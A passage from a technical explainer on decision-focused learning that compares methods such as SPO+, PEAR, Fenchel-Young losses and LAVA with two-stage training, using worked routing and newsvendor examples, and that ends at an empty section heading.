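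Joint calibration is hard to reach or even check when a forecast covers thousands of roads, because the same complete list of predicted times may never occur twice. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions (2021)* proposes a weaker condition, decision calibration, which requires predicted and actual losses to agree on average for the actions that a given set of decision rules would take. In the example, the analyst would compare predicted and actual times over the days on which the optimizer chooses route A, and would find the missing 10 minutes. The guarantee covers the average over all cases, not any individual decision. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts (2025)* shows that under this condition, as under full calibration, acting on the forecast is the best policy in a worst-case sense.

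A calibration check on past data can miss the problem if past decisions differed from the ones now being recommended. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests this by simulating a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. In the simulation, no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method fits a model to past placements, optimizes the assignment, and uses a model to estimate the gain. The estimated gain in employment was around 60%, but the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, from the same kind of method, range from 22% to 75%.

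The models were accurate and well calibrated on held-out data. But held-out data contain the placements that officials made, and the optimizer picks different ones, especially those whose outcomes the model overestimates. Evaluating the assignment with a second model, fitted on separate data, does not solve this. The separate data keep the two models from sharing one sample's chance errors, but both can still have the same systematic error, for instance because both pull their estimates toward the average where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues looked at 55 *Management Science* papers from the past decade that report gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two relied on a model to evaluate them. The simulation shows that this method can report large gains where none exist, but it does not show that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their critique,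 one of the refugee-matching teams established gains with a method that does not rely on a model of the outcomes.

Bayesian calibration can be inaccurate if the prior is wrong. In the example with a disappointment of 0.60, the true values have a variance of 1. If the analyst believes the variance is 4, the formula multiplies each estimate by 4/5 instead of 1/2. The modeled value is then 0.96 and the realized value is still 0.60, so a disappointment of 0.36 remains. If the analyst believes the variance is 1/4, the multiplier is 1/5, and the realized value exceeds the modeled value by 0.36. Regret is 0.25 in all these cases, but only because the noise is equal. With unequal noise, a wrong prior can also lead to the wrong choice.

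Analysts can estimate the prior from the spread of past estimates, which works better with thousands of past experiments than with three options. Even then, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, who run large-scale experiments at Meta, warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably most of all when the analyst has selected the winners.

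A delivery firm with travel times for every road is better placed than a refugee agency, because it can run its model and optimizer on past mornings not used in training and compare the predicted and actual times of the routes they select. If those routes take on average 4 minutes longer than predicted, the firm can add 4 minutes to each time it quotes. This removes the average disappointment as long as conditions stay the same, without changing any van's route.

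## How a model is trained through an optimizer

Most forecasting models learn by gradient descent. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. When the loss is regret, the chain rule of calculus splits the calculation into three factors:

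change in regret per change in parameter = (regret per decision) × (decision per forecast) × (forecast per parameter)

The middle factor, the derivative of the decision with respect to the prediction, is the obstacle to training. In a linear problem, it is zero inside each cone, where the decision stays the same, and undefined at the boundaries between cones, where the decision jumps.

Suppose, as before, that route A truly takes 10 minutes and route B takes 14. Raising the forecast for B from 9 to 9.01 minutes leaves the regret at 4 minutes, so the gradient is zero.

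Averaging over more mornings does not help, because gradient descent calculates each morning's gradient separately and every one is zero. Yet in the earlier example, where the model underestimates route B by ε, the average excess regret was ε²/20, which rises smoothly with ε. *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients* (Gupta and Huang, 2024) identifies this difference between the average of the gradients and the gradient of the average regret as the reason standard training fails on regret.

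Minimizing regret without gradients is no easier in general. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that one special case of regret minimization is finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. That problem is often NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Practical methods therefore replace the loss, the optimizer or both with something that has a usable gradient.

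### SPO+

SPO+ replaces the loss. Its derivation starts from regret, c·ŵ − z(c). The predicted cost of the decision taken, ŵ, is z(ĉ), so adding and subtracting twice that amount gives

regret = (c − 2ĉ)·ŵ + 2z(ĉ) − z(c)

Elmachtoub and Grigas then make two substitutions, neither of which can lower the right-hand side. They replace ŵ with whichever feasible decision makes the first term largest. They also replace z(ĉ), the lowest predicted cost, with the predicted cost of the truly best decision, ĉ·w*(c). The result is

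SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of (c − 2ĉ)·w + 2ĉ·w*(c) − z(c)

This loss is never smaller than regret, and it is convex in the forecast, which means it has no dips above its lowest level. The training problem is also convex if the forecasting model is linear, but not if it is a neural network, whichever loss the analyst uses.

The loss has kinks, so it has a subgradient, which does the job of a gradient at points where the slope changes abruptly:

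2 · (w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c))

The vector 2ĉ − c is the forecast with its error doubled. The formula compares the best decision under the true costs with the best decision under this exaggerated forecast. Training lowers the predicted cost of roads that only the first decision uses and raises the predicted cost of roads that only the second uses.

In this example of one update, the true times for the two routes are c = (10, 14) and the forecast is ĉ = (10, 9).

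1. The best decision under the true times is route A, or (1, 0).
2. The exaggerated forecast is 2ĉ − c = (20 − 10, 18 − 14) = (10, 4), and the best decision under it is route B, or (0, 1).
3. The subgradient is 2 · ((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (2, −2).
4. With a step size of 0.5, the new forecast is (10, 9) − 0.5 · (2, −2) = (9, 10).

The van now takes route A and the regret is zero, but training continues because the exaggerated forecast, now (8, 6), still favours B. A second update moves the forecast to (8, 11) and the exaggerated forecast to (6, 8). Both decisions are then route A, so the subgradient is zero. SPO+ fell from 6 to 2 to 0 over the two updates, while regret fell from 4 to 0 with the first.

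For two routes, the loss simplifies to

SPO+ = max(0, true gap − 2 · predicted gap)

where each gap is the time of the slower route minus the time of the truly faster one. The loss reaches zero once the predicted gap is at least half the true gap, so it builds in a safety margin that is larger when a mistake would cost more. With equal stakes in every case, it is the hinge loss, which statisticians have long used to train classifiers. The updates never constrained the level of the forecasts, however. The forecast for route A was exactly right before training and is 2 minutes too low afterwards.

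Over many cases, training with SPO+ can produce cost forecasts at the right level. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean, and only one decision is optimal at the mean, then the mean is the forecast with the lowest average SPO+. The loss contains the factor 2 because any other positive multiplier would make the best forecast a rescaled mean. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can produce any forecast. Under those assumptions, squared error also recovers the mean, without requiring symmetry.

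Symmetry is a real restriction for travel times, where long delays are more common than equally large savings. In the earlier ring-road example (20 minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 80 on the tenth, against a constant 25 through town), a model without accident reports has to make the same forecast every morning. If d is the predicted ring-road time minus the predicted town time, the average loss is

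0.9 · max(0, 5 + 2d) + 0.1 · max(0, 55 − 2d)

This is lowest at d = −2.5, so under the trained model the van takes the ring road every morning and averages 26 minutes instead of 25. Training on squared error gives d = 1 and the right route. SPO+ can therefore raise regret even on the kind of problem it was designed for, although the example is deliberately lopsided.

The analyst can compute w*(c) for every past case in advance, so each update requires only one call to the solver, to find w*(2ĉ − c). Any solver works, including one for whole-number decisions. If the model is linear and the constraints are a known list of linear inequalities, the analyst can instead write the entire training task as one large linear program. Elmachtoub and Grigas recommend the linear program for small and medium datasets and gradient methods for large ones.

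### Differentiating a smoothed optimizer

Another approach keeps regret as the loss and changes the optimizer so that its decisions move gradually. Problems with a strictly convex objective, such as the earlier portfolio example, already have this property. Write the objective as φ(w) + ĉ·w, where φ is the known curved part. At the best decision, no permitted small change lowers the objective, which gives a set of equations called the optimality conditions:

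∇φ(w) + ĉ + Jᵀy = 0 and J·w = b

Here ∇φ is the gradient of φ, the rows of J are the constraints that hold with no slack, b contains their limits, and y contains a price for each constraint. If the forecast changes by a small amount dĉ and the same constraints stay binding, the decision must change by an amount dw that keeps both equations true:

H·dw + Jᵀ·dy = −dĉ and J·dw = 0

H contains the second derivatives of φ, which measure its curvature. The equations are linear, so the training procedure can solve them for dw and obtain the missing middle factor of the chain rule.

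OptNet, which Amos and Kolter published in 2017, made it possible to train a model through a quadratic program (a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints). Donti and colleagues used the same technique for their electricity-scheduling problem, and later software extended it to other convex problems. Machine-learning researchers use the term "differentiable optimization layer" for an optimization problem built into a neural network in this way.

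A linear problem has no curvature, so H is zero and the equations have no unique solution. Wilder and colleagues add some by including a small quadratic term, (λ/2)·‖w‖², in the objective. With two routes, and a fleet that can split between them, the smoothed optimizer sends this share of the vans along route A:

1/2 + (ĉ_B − ĉ_A)/(2λ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

With forecasts of 10 minutes for A and 9 for B, and λ = 2, a quarter of the fleet takes A, and the true average time is 13 minutes. Adding a minute to the forecast for B moves another quarter of the fleet to A, which saves 1 minute on average, so training now has a nonzero gradient. With λ = 0.5, the whole fleet takes B and the gradient is zero again. In this example, the gradient is nonzero only when the two forecasts differ by less than λ. A small λ therefore leaves many cases without a gradient, but a large λ trains the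 model for a noticeably different problem.

General-purpose layers can also be slow and unstable. Lee and colleagues note that OptNet rearranges the equations into a symmetric form that can magnify rounding errors, and that the popular package CvxpyLayers converts quadratic programs into another type of problem, which rules out faster specialized solvers. Their own method, PEAR (short for Projected Error As Regret-gradient), uses the result described earlier, that the gradient of regret is the forecast error with its irrelevant part removed and the rest rescaled by curvature:

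gradient = P·(ĉ − c), with P = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

PEAR calls an ordinary solver, identifies the binding constraints, and solves a small linear system with one equation for each. In the two-route example, the forecast error is (0, −5). The shares must add up to one, so an error common to both routes doesn't affect the choice. Subtracting the average error of −2.5 leaves (2.5, −2.5), and dividing by λ = 2 gives a gradient of (1.25, −1.25). A step of size 1 changes the forecasts to 8.75 and 10.25, which makes route A the better choice. The effect of B's forecast is 1.25 here, compared with 1 above, because PEAR counts the smoothing term as part of the cost.

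On linear problems the gradient often remains weak even after smoothing, so Lee and colleagues let the analyst add back some of the removed error. This moves training partway back toward ordinary training for accuracy.

They tested PEAR on shortest paths through a 5-by-5 grid, using a linear model to forecast costs that followed a curve. With a fourth-degree curve, PEAR trained in 23.5 seconds on average and SPO+ in 41.8, and their regret was almost identical, at 0.77% and 0.76% of the best achievable cost. With an eighth-degree curve, PEAR took 38 seconds and SPO+ took 43. PEAR's regret was slightly lower, at 4.2% against 4.4%, but each method's regret varied by more than a percentage point between runs.

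The gain was clearer on a knapsack problem with 100 items. With 10% noise in the item values, regret was 0.49% for PEAR and 0.81% for SPO+. In the noise-free runs, SPO+ reached the 600-second limit at every setting, so some of PEAR's advantage may come from having had time to finish. On portfolios of shares in large American companies, PEAR trained in 122 seconds, compared with 148 for OptNet's software and 322 for CvxpyLayers. Its average regret was also about 2 percentage points lower, but each method's results varied by about 7 points across five runs.

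### Adding noise to the forecast

Random noise can smooth an optimizer without changing its objective. Berthet and colleagues proposed this in 2020. Their method adds noise to the forecast many times, solves the original problem each time, and averages the decisions:

smoothed decision = E[w*(ĉ + σZ)]

Z is the random noise and σ sets its size. Suppose we add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 minute to each forecast in the two-route example. Route B, with a forecast of 9 minutes against the other route's 10, is then faster in 76% of the draws, so the average decision is (0.24, 0.76). This average changes gradually with the forecast, even though each draw picks a single route.

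Berthet and colleagues combine this with a Fenchel–Young loss, a type of convex loss whose gradient here is the difference between two decisions:

w*(c) − E[w*(ĉ + σZ)]

In the example, the gradient is (1, 0) − (0.24, 0.76) = (0.76, −0.76). A step of size 1 moves the forecasts to 9.24 and 9.76, so the van takes route A. The method works with any solver for a linear objective, including solvers for whole-number decisions, but it needs one solve for every draw. Using fewer draws saves time but makes the gradient noisier.

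The gradient contains the best decision but not the true costs, so the method also works when a firm has a record of the best routes but not of travel times. Without travel times, however, training can't account for how much time a wrong route loses. In the ring-road data, the ring road is the best route on 90% of mornings. Training ends once the noisy optimizer chooses it 90% of the time. The van in use, whose forecast has no noise, then takes the ring road every day and loses almost an hour on each of the other 10% of mornings.

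Gupta and Huang perturb the forecast in the direction of the true costs instead of at random. Their method uses a property of the lowest predicted cost, z(ĉ). If each road's forecast changes by a small multiple of its true cost, z changes at the rate c·w*(ĉ), which is the realized cost of the chosen decision. A difference between two values of z therefore approximates the realized cost:

(1/h) · (z(ĉ) − z(ĉ − h·c))

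The gradient is (1/h) · (w*(ĉ) − w*(ĉ − h·c)), where the step size h is a small positive number. Computing it takes two calls to the solver. In the two-route example, with the forecast for A fixed at 10, the realized cost drops abruptly from 14 to 10 when the forecast for B passes 10. The approximation replaces this drop with a straight ramp as the forecast for B goes from 10 to 10 + 4h. As h shrinks, the ramp gets steeper and approaches the true drop.

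Only forecasts on the ramp have a gradient, and a forecast of 9 isn't on it. A second version takes the difference between ĉ + h·c and ĉ − h·c, which centres the ramp on 10. With h = 0.5, the ramp runs from 8 to 12 and includes the forecast of 9. A small h makes the loss accurate but hard to minimize, because few cases have a gradient and those gradients are large. Gupta and Huang suggest reducing h as the dataset grows, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

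With that choice, they prove that the model with the lowest average loss approaches the best model in its family as data accumulate, even if the family doesn't contain the true relationship. The known guarantees for SPO+ require that it does. On the ring-road data, the new loss is lowest for forecasts that correctly send the van through town.

The guarantee depends on two conditions that may not hold. First, the forecasts must be spread smoothly over the cases, which fails if many cases receive the same forecast. Second, training must find the model with the lowest loss. The loss is not convex, and in the worst case finding its minimum is as hard as minimizing regret itself. Gupta and Huang argue, based on experiments rather than a proof, that gradient descent usually finds a good solution in practice.

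### Replacing the solver

Training spends most of its computing time solving the optimization problem again and again. With 1,000 past cases, 50 passes through them and one solve per case in each pass, training needs 50,000 solves. If each solve takes a hundredth of a second, as for a small routing problem, this adds up to about 8 minutes. For a scheduling problem that takes a minute to solve, it would be almost five weeks.

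Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, avoid these repeated solves with a basic fact about linear programs. A corner of the feasible set is optimal if and only if none of the neighbouring corners, those joined to it by an edge, has a lower cost. Checking whether a forecast leads to the right decision therefore requires only the neighbours of the truly best corner, which the analyst can list before training. Their loss, called LAVA, adds up a penalty for each neighbour v:

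sum over neighbours v of max(ĉ·w*(c) − ĉ·v, −ε)

The penalty falls as the best corner's predicted cost drops relative to the neighbour's, until the best corner's cost is lower by ε. In the two-route example, B is A's only neighbour, and forecasts of 10 for A and 9 for B give a loss of 1. With ε = 0.1, training stops once the forecast for B is 0.1 above the forecast for A.

Without the cut-off, the model could keep lowering its loss by widening the margin in cases it already gets right. When Berden and colleagues removed the cut-off, regret on randomly generated linear programs rose from 1.6% to 16.6%. Like the Fenchel–Young loss, LAVA uses the best decisions and not the true costs, so it reflects how serious a mistake is only through the neighbours' predicted costs.

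On random linear programs and knapsack problems with several limits, LAVA trained much faster than SPO+ and the Fenchel–Young method, with regret close to theirs. Its advantage was smaller on shortest-path problems, where more constraints meet at a corner than are needed to define it. Such a corner has many algebraic descriptions, and LAVA has to work through some of them to find the neighbouring corners. With 100 variables and 30 extra constraints at a corner, there are at least 38 billion descriptions. Berden and colleagues use a rule that skips most of them, but shortest paths still took LAVA the longest, although they were the smallest problems in the study. Lee and colleagues also found that LAVA did less well on shortest paths. On their grid with the eighth-degree curve, it took 44.5 seconds, slightly longer than SPO+, and its regret was higher, at 6.2%.

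Another way to reduce the number of solves is to learn an approximation of regret, as locally optimized decision losses do. Shah and colleagues introduced these losses in 2022, and Liu describes them as simple convex functions, one for each past case, that the analyst fits to sampled values of the decision loss. For each morning, the procedure generates many possible forecasts, solves the routing problem for each, and records the decision loss of the resulting route. It then fits, for example, a squared error with a separate weight for each road, which gives a large weight to roads where errors change the route. Training the forecaster on the fitted functions takes no further solves. A later version, efficient global losses, learns a single rule that produces these weights from the features, so similar cases share information.

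These methods treat the optimizer as a black box, so they can handle nonlinear costs and uncertain constraints, provided the analyst can assign a penalty to a failed plan. But a bowl-shaped function can't reproduce the steps of the true regret, however many samples the analyst collects. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via On-line Trainable Surrogates* (Signorelli and Lombardi, 2025) replaces this function with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that estimates both a value and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each training case has its own Gaussian process.

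1. The forecasting model makes a forecast for the case.
2. The Gaussian process estimates the regret of that forecast.
3. If the estimate is certain enough, training uses its gradient and makes no call to the solver.
4. Otherwise the procedure tries a random forecast near the model's own, solves the real problem for it, and adds the resulting regret to the data of the Gaussian process. Training uses a slower gradient estimate, which makes nearby forecasts more likely if they led to low regret.

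A Gaussian process that matched regret exactly would also be flat wherever regret is flat, so Signorelli and Lombardi fit it to an average of regret over random changes in the forecast. In the two-route example, if the forecast for B varies with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the averaged regret is about 3.4 at a forecast of 9 minutes and 2 at a forecast of 10. The averaged regret therefore has a slope where the true regret is flat.

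The tests of this method used covering problems, where the goal is to find the cheapest collection of sets that supplies enough of every item. With 250 sets available, training took 289 seconds, while training with the slower estimate alone was still running at the 900-second limit. With 1,000 sets, the method took 818 seconds and reached a regret of 1.5, compared with 3.5 for the slower estimate, which again did not finish. In the smaller tests, the method cut the number of solves by almost a factor of ten.

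Reducing the number of solves still worsens the decisions somewhat. The full version of the method includes an initial round of sampling that lowers the Gaussian processes' uncertainty early on. Without this round, training on a knapsack problem with uncertain values needed 88 solves per case instead of 35, but the regret fell from 106 to 58. SPO+ did significantly better than all the black-box methods on the one problem where it applied, and Signorelli and Lombardi recommend such specialized methods whenever their assumptions hold.

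An analyst can also approximate the optimizer itself. In *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making*, Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025) train a neural network, ProjectNet, to produce nearly optimal decisions from a given set of costs. An ordinary network might output a route with a gap or a schedule that exceeds a generator's capacity. After each layer, ProjectNet therefore moves its draft decision to the nearest point that satisfies one constraint, then does the same for the next, and so on until the draft is close to satisfying them all. The forecasting model then trains through ProjectNet, which runs quickly and has ordinary gradients.

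Cristian and colleagues call this meta-optimization, because the network learns how to optimize. They report that training was 2 to 10 times faster than with other end-to-end methods, at the same accuracy, and that the advantage grew with problem size. On a matching task, ProjectNet's decisions were up to 12.5% better than those of a standard iterative method with the same number of steps. Liu cautions that a learned solver's errors enter the training loss, so the forecaster may adapt to mistakes the real optimizer would not make.

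The table gives approximate numbers of solves for the example with 1,000 cases and 50 passes. Most follow from the formulas. The figure for Gaussian processes is based on the 30 to 42 solves per case that Signorelli and Lombardi needed without sharing samples between cases. The figure for locally optimized losses is based on the 250 samples per case in their comparison.

| Method | Solves | Suitable problems |
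|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | none | any |
| SPO+ | 51,000 | linear objective, known constraints |
| Differentiable layers | 50,000, each with a linear system | convex problems, or linear ones after smoothing |
| PEAR | 50,000, each with a small linear system | quadratic objective, or linear after smoothing |
| Fenchel–Young loss, 10 draws | 501,000 | linear objective, known constraints |
| Gupta and Huang's losses | 100,000 | linear objective, known constraints |
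| LAVA | 1,000, plus the search for neighbours | linear programs |
| Locally optimized losses | 250,000, all before training | any with a computable regret |
| Gaussian processes | 30,000 to 42,000 | any with a computable regret |
| ProjectNet | none while the forecaster trains | convex problems |

The number of solves is only a rough guide to running time. Solves done before training can run in parallel, and analysts can reuse both these solves and LAVA's lists of neighbours when they try other model settings.

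### Soft in training, exact in use

Several of these methods train the forecasting model with a softer optimizer than the one that will use its forecasts. The quadratic term splits the fleet between two routes, and the noise averages over many decisions that could be optimal. For problems with whole-number decisions, Berden and colleagues and Lee and colleagues train on a relaxed version in which a knapsack can hold fractions of an item. After training, the firm removes the softening and uses the exact optimum for each forecast.

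With forecasts of 10 and 9 minutes and λ = 2, the smoothed optimizer sends a quarter of the fleet along route A, but the deployed optimizer sends every van along B. An option that ranks slightly below the best receives some weight during training, much as it would under mild optimization, but none in use, so a forecast that is too low by a minute can still decide the route. Low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee low regret in use, and analysts usually stop training when regret under the exact optimizer no longer improves on a separate set of cases.

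The constraints can also change between training and use. Lee and colleagues trained models for trips across the grid in one direction, then swapped the start and the destination. Regret rose sharply for the decision-trained models, though least for PEAR. The model trained for accuracy held up best because it had learned the times of all roads equally. But when they cut the capacity of the knapsack by 40%, the accuracy-trained model lost more than the decision-trained ones, probably because choosing items depends on their ranking, which decision-focused training targets. A delivery firm that moves its depot may therefore have to retrain its decision-trained model in full, even if no travel time in the city has changed.

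## When training for decisions beats training for accuracy

Retraining a decision-focused model whenever the depot moves is worthwhile only if the model makes better decisions than one trained for accuracy. The usual argument that it does depends on the forecasting model being misspecified, because otherwise training involves no trade-off between errors. When the model family is correct, two-stage training can learn faster, by an amount that depends on the problem.

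The comparisons below measure regret against the best decision that the features allow, so a perfect model has a regret of zero.

### Choosing which cases to get wrong

A misspecified model can't forecast every case well. Gupta and Huang point out that training for accuracy typically makes it forecast rare cases poorly, whereas training for decisions puts the larger errors where they do little harm to the decision.

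The researchers test the argument on a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether a firm should accept an extra delivery job. The job's expected net cost depends on one feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 2. The cost is 2 when x is 0 and falls by 4 per unit of x until x reaches 0.55, where it is −0.2. Beyond that point, the researchers vary the slope. The model is a straight line, so it can fit the relationship exactly if the slope stays at −4, but not if the slope is 0 and the cost stays at −0.2.

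The firm should accept the job whenever x is above 0.5. A falling line that crosses zero at 0.5 always gives the right decision, whatever the second slope is. But when the second slope is 0, the line with the smallest squared error crosses zero at about 1.14, so the firm turns down profitable jobs in about a third of all cases.

When the linear model was correct, the training method hardly mattered. Even with 20 training cases, every method's regret was below 0.6% of the best achievable value. With 80 cases, regret rose quickly under two-stage training as the true relationship became more curved, and more slowly under Gupta and Huang's own losses. SPO+ did nearly as badly as two-stage training, so a loss designed for decisions doesn't guarantee much improvement. The noise in this test was skewed, which violates an assumption of the theory behind SPO+, but misspecification still hurt SPO+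 significantly when the noise was symmetric.

### A correct model with one unknown

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) examines the opposite situation, in which the model family is right. In its smallest example, a planner sees a feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and chooses a number z in the same range. The average cost is x·z, so the best choice is −1 when x is positive and 1 when x is negative. Each past case records x and a noisy unit cost y, which equals x plus a normal error with variance σ².

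The model forecasts a cost of x − θ, where θ is a single unknown number whose true value is 0. A planner who relies on an estimate of θ switches decisions at x = θ instead of x = 0. If θ is positive, the decision is wrong whenever x lies between 0 and θ, which happens in a fraction θ/2 of cases. Each mistake costs 2x, or θ on average, so

regret = θ²/2

Two-stage training estimates θ by least squares, which here means averaging x − y over the n past cases. The estimate is right on average and has a variance of σ²/n, so

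average regret of two-stage training = σ²/(2n)

Decision-focused training picks the θ whose decisions would have cost least on the past cases. Its regret is harder to calculate, so Hu and colleagues simulated it with σ² = 1, using 500 replications at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. On a log-log plot, regret fell with a slope of −1.02 for two-stage training, or about 1/n, and −0.669 for decision-focused training, or about 1/n^(2/3). Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes about 10 times as much data with two-stage training and about 32 times as much with decision-focused training.

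### What the decision loss throws away

Suppose two neighbouring past cases have x = 0.10 and x = 0.14. Every θ between these values leads to the same decision in every past case, so the decision loss is the same. Squared error still varies with θ because it compares each forecast with the recorded cost, even when the decision is obvious.

The loss of information is clearest when there is no noise. A single past case then determines θ exactly, so two-stage training has zero regret. Decision-focused training can only narrow the switch down to the gap between two neighbouring cases, and its regret falls only as 1/n².

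With noise, the gaps matter less than the small number of cases that affect the choice. Moving the switching point from 0 to t changes the decision in only about n·t/2 past cases. This adds n·t²/2 to the total cost of those decisions, but the noise in their recorded costs has a standard deviation of about 2σ·√(n·t/2). With 1,000 cases and σ = 1, the added cost equals the standard deviation at t = 0.2, so decision-focused training can't reliably reject a switching point that is off by somewhat less than that. Two-stage training uses all 1,000 cases to estimate θ, and its typical error is about 0.03. In general, the added cost equals the standard deviation when t is proportional to 1/n^(1/3). Regret is proportional to t², so it is proportional to 1/n^(2/3), as in the simulation.

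### Rates for linear problems

Hu and colleagues prove that the gap also arises beyond this example. For linear problems with a correct model family, how fast regret falls depends on how often the best decision nearly ties with the next best. They assume that the share of cases in which the two differ in expected cost by less than δ shrinks at least as fast as δ^α. In the earlier example where route B's expected cost varied evenly between 5 and 15 minutes, α is 1, because halving δ halves the share of near-ties. A larger α means that near-ties are rarer. The table gives the guaranteed rates, without logarithmic factors.

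| α | Two-stage training | Decision-focused training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit on near-ties) | 1/n^0.5 | 1/n^0.5 |
| 1 | 1/n | 1/n^0.67 |
| 2 | 1/n^1.5 | 1/n^0.75 |
| 4 | 1/n^2.5 | 1/n^0.83 |

Earlier theory found no difference between the methods because it allowed for arbitrarily many near-ties. In that worst case, shown in the top row, both methods are equally slow. Any particular problem has some limit on near-ties, and two-stage training benefits more from that limit. For α = 1, the two-stage rate also follows from the earlier result that regret grows with the square of small forecast errors, since forecast errors in a simple correct model shrink as 1/√n.

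Hu and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a faster rate than those in the right-hand column if it assumes only that the best decision rule is among the candidates. Two-stage training guarantees a faster rate because it also assumes that the model family contains the true average costs. When that assumption is false, two-stage training loses this advantage and may not find the best decision rule that the family offers.

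The proofs cover exact minimization of the decision loss, not surrogates such as SPO+. But the guarantee for SPO+ also requires a correct model family, and in that case Hu and colleagues expect two-stage training to do better.

### Smooth costs and the Cramér–Rao bound

For nonlinear objectives such as the newsvendor's, two-stage training usually fits a probability distribution by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the past data most probable. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares this with decision-focused training for problems where the expected cost and the best decision vary smoothly with the parameters.

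If the model family is correct and the sample size n is large, average regret falls as 1/n under both methods, but with a smaller constant under two-stage training. The probability that regret exceeds any given threshold is also at least as low under two-stage training, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance. A planner who cares mostly about avoiding very bad outcomes would therefore choose two-stage training, as would one who cares about the average.

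The reason is a classical limit on how precisely anyone can estimate a parameter. At the best decision, a small change in the parameters has no first-order effect on expected cost, so regret depends on the square of the estimation error:

regret ≈ ½ · (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ)

Here θ is the true parameter vector, θ̂ is the estimate, and H contains the second derivatives of the expected cost. H doesn't depend on the estimation method, so the method with the smaller estimation variance has the smaller regret. The Cramér–Rao bound sets a minimum for that variance, and maximum likelihood reaches it in large samples. Decision-focused training estimates the same parameters, so it can equal maximum likelihood but not beat it.

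A newsvendor example shows the size of the effect. Suppose, as before, that a copy costs 1 and a missed sale costs 4, so the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. Daily demand is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so the best order is 6.7 copies above the mean. The seller knows the standard deviation but not the mean.

Two-stage training sets the order by averaging past demand and adding 6.7 copies. After 100 days, that order has a standard error of 1 copy. Decision-focused training chooses the mean whose order would have cost least in the past, and that order is the 75th percentile of the 100 recorded demands. Its standard error is 1.36 copies, because a sample percentile doesn't depend on how far the other demands lie above or below it. Regret is proportional to the square of the error, so it is about 86% higher with decision-focused training, and the seller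 needs about 86% more data to match two-stage training.

### The order reverses when the model is wrong

With a misspecified family, more data generally doesn't bring either method's regret to zero. Two-stage training converges to the distribution in the family that is closest to the truth by a statistical measure of distance. Decision-focused training converges to the parameters whose decisions have the lowest true cost. Elmachtoub and colleagues find that its limiting regret is therefore never higher than that of two-stage training. They extend their results for both correct and misspecified families to problems with known constraints and to decisions that depend on features.

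Suppose the newsvendor believes that the standard deviation is 5 when it is really 10. Two-stage training still estimates the mean correctly but adds only 3.4 copies to it, so the order stays 3.4 copies too low no matter how long the records are. Decision-focused training still finds the 75th percentile, because it sets the mean 3.4 copies too high to make up for the wrong standard deviation.

The result is less clear when the mistake is smaller. The table shows the approximate average daily regret, calculated with large-sample formulas, when the seller assumes a standard deviation of 10, 9 or 5. Decision-focused training leads to the same orders under all three assumptions.

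| Days of data | Two-stage, assumes 10 (correct) | Two-stage, assumes 9 | Two-stage, assumes 5 | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

For a seller who wrongly assumes a spread of 9, two-stage training is still better until there are roughly 180 days of data. The wrong spread adds a fixed 0.03 a day to the regret of two-stage training, while decision-focused training has a noisier estimate, which adds regret that shrinks as the data grows.

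### Slightly wrong models

The results so far describe a model that is exactly right, or one that is wrong while the sample grows without limit. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, study the cases in between. They assume that the truth lies slightly outside the model family, at a distance that shrinks as the sample grows. This is a mathematical device to keep the model's error comparable in size to the error from limited data, which would otherwise vanish from the large-sample calculation.

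Average regret has a variance part, which comes from the randomness of the sample, and a bias part, which comes from using the wrong model. Two-stage training has lower variance, while decision-focused training has lower bias. Total regret depends on how the model's error compares with 1/√n, the usual size of sampling error for a sample of size n.

- If the model's error is much smaller, variance dominates and two-stage training has the lower regret.
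- If the two are similar in size, either method can win.
- If the model's error is much larger, bias dominates and decision-focused training has the lower regret.

Lan and colleagues also include a method that uses no model and picks the single decision with the lowest average cost on past data. It has almost no bias but the highest variance, so decision-focused training falls in the middle on both. In their simulated newsvendor problem, decision-focused training had the lowest regret of the three methods when the errors from bias and variance were similar in size. The model-free method is hard to use when the decision depends on features. As Elmachtoub and colleagues explain, it could fit a separate best decision to every past case, leaving no way to choose a decision for a new one.

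The kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose the model assumes normal demand with a known spread and an unknown mean, but true demand is tilted slightly toward busy days. Demand is then no longer normal, but the tilt has nearly the same effect as a higher mean, which the model can represent. Lan and colleagues prove that such errors add almost nothing to regret under any of the methods. If the assumed spread is wrong, however, no choice of mean can reproduce the true spread's effect, and the error from two-stage training carries over to the order.

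These results hold for smooth nonlinear costs, independent data from a single distribution, and problems without features or binding constraints, so they do not directly cover route planning. They also apply to large samples. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on regret for finite samples and reaches a similar conclusion. Decision-focused training improves the two largest terms of regret when the model is misspecified, but two-stage training can do better when the model is nearly correct.

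### Are real models wrong enough?

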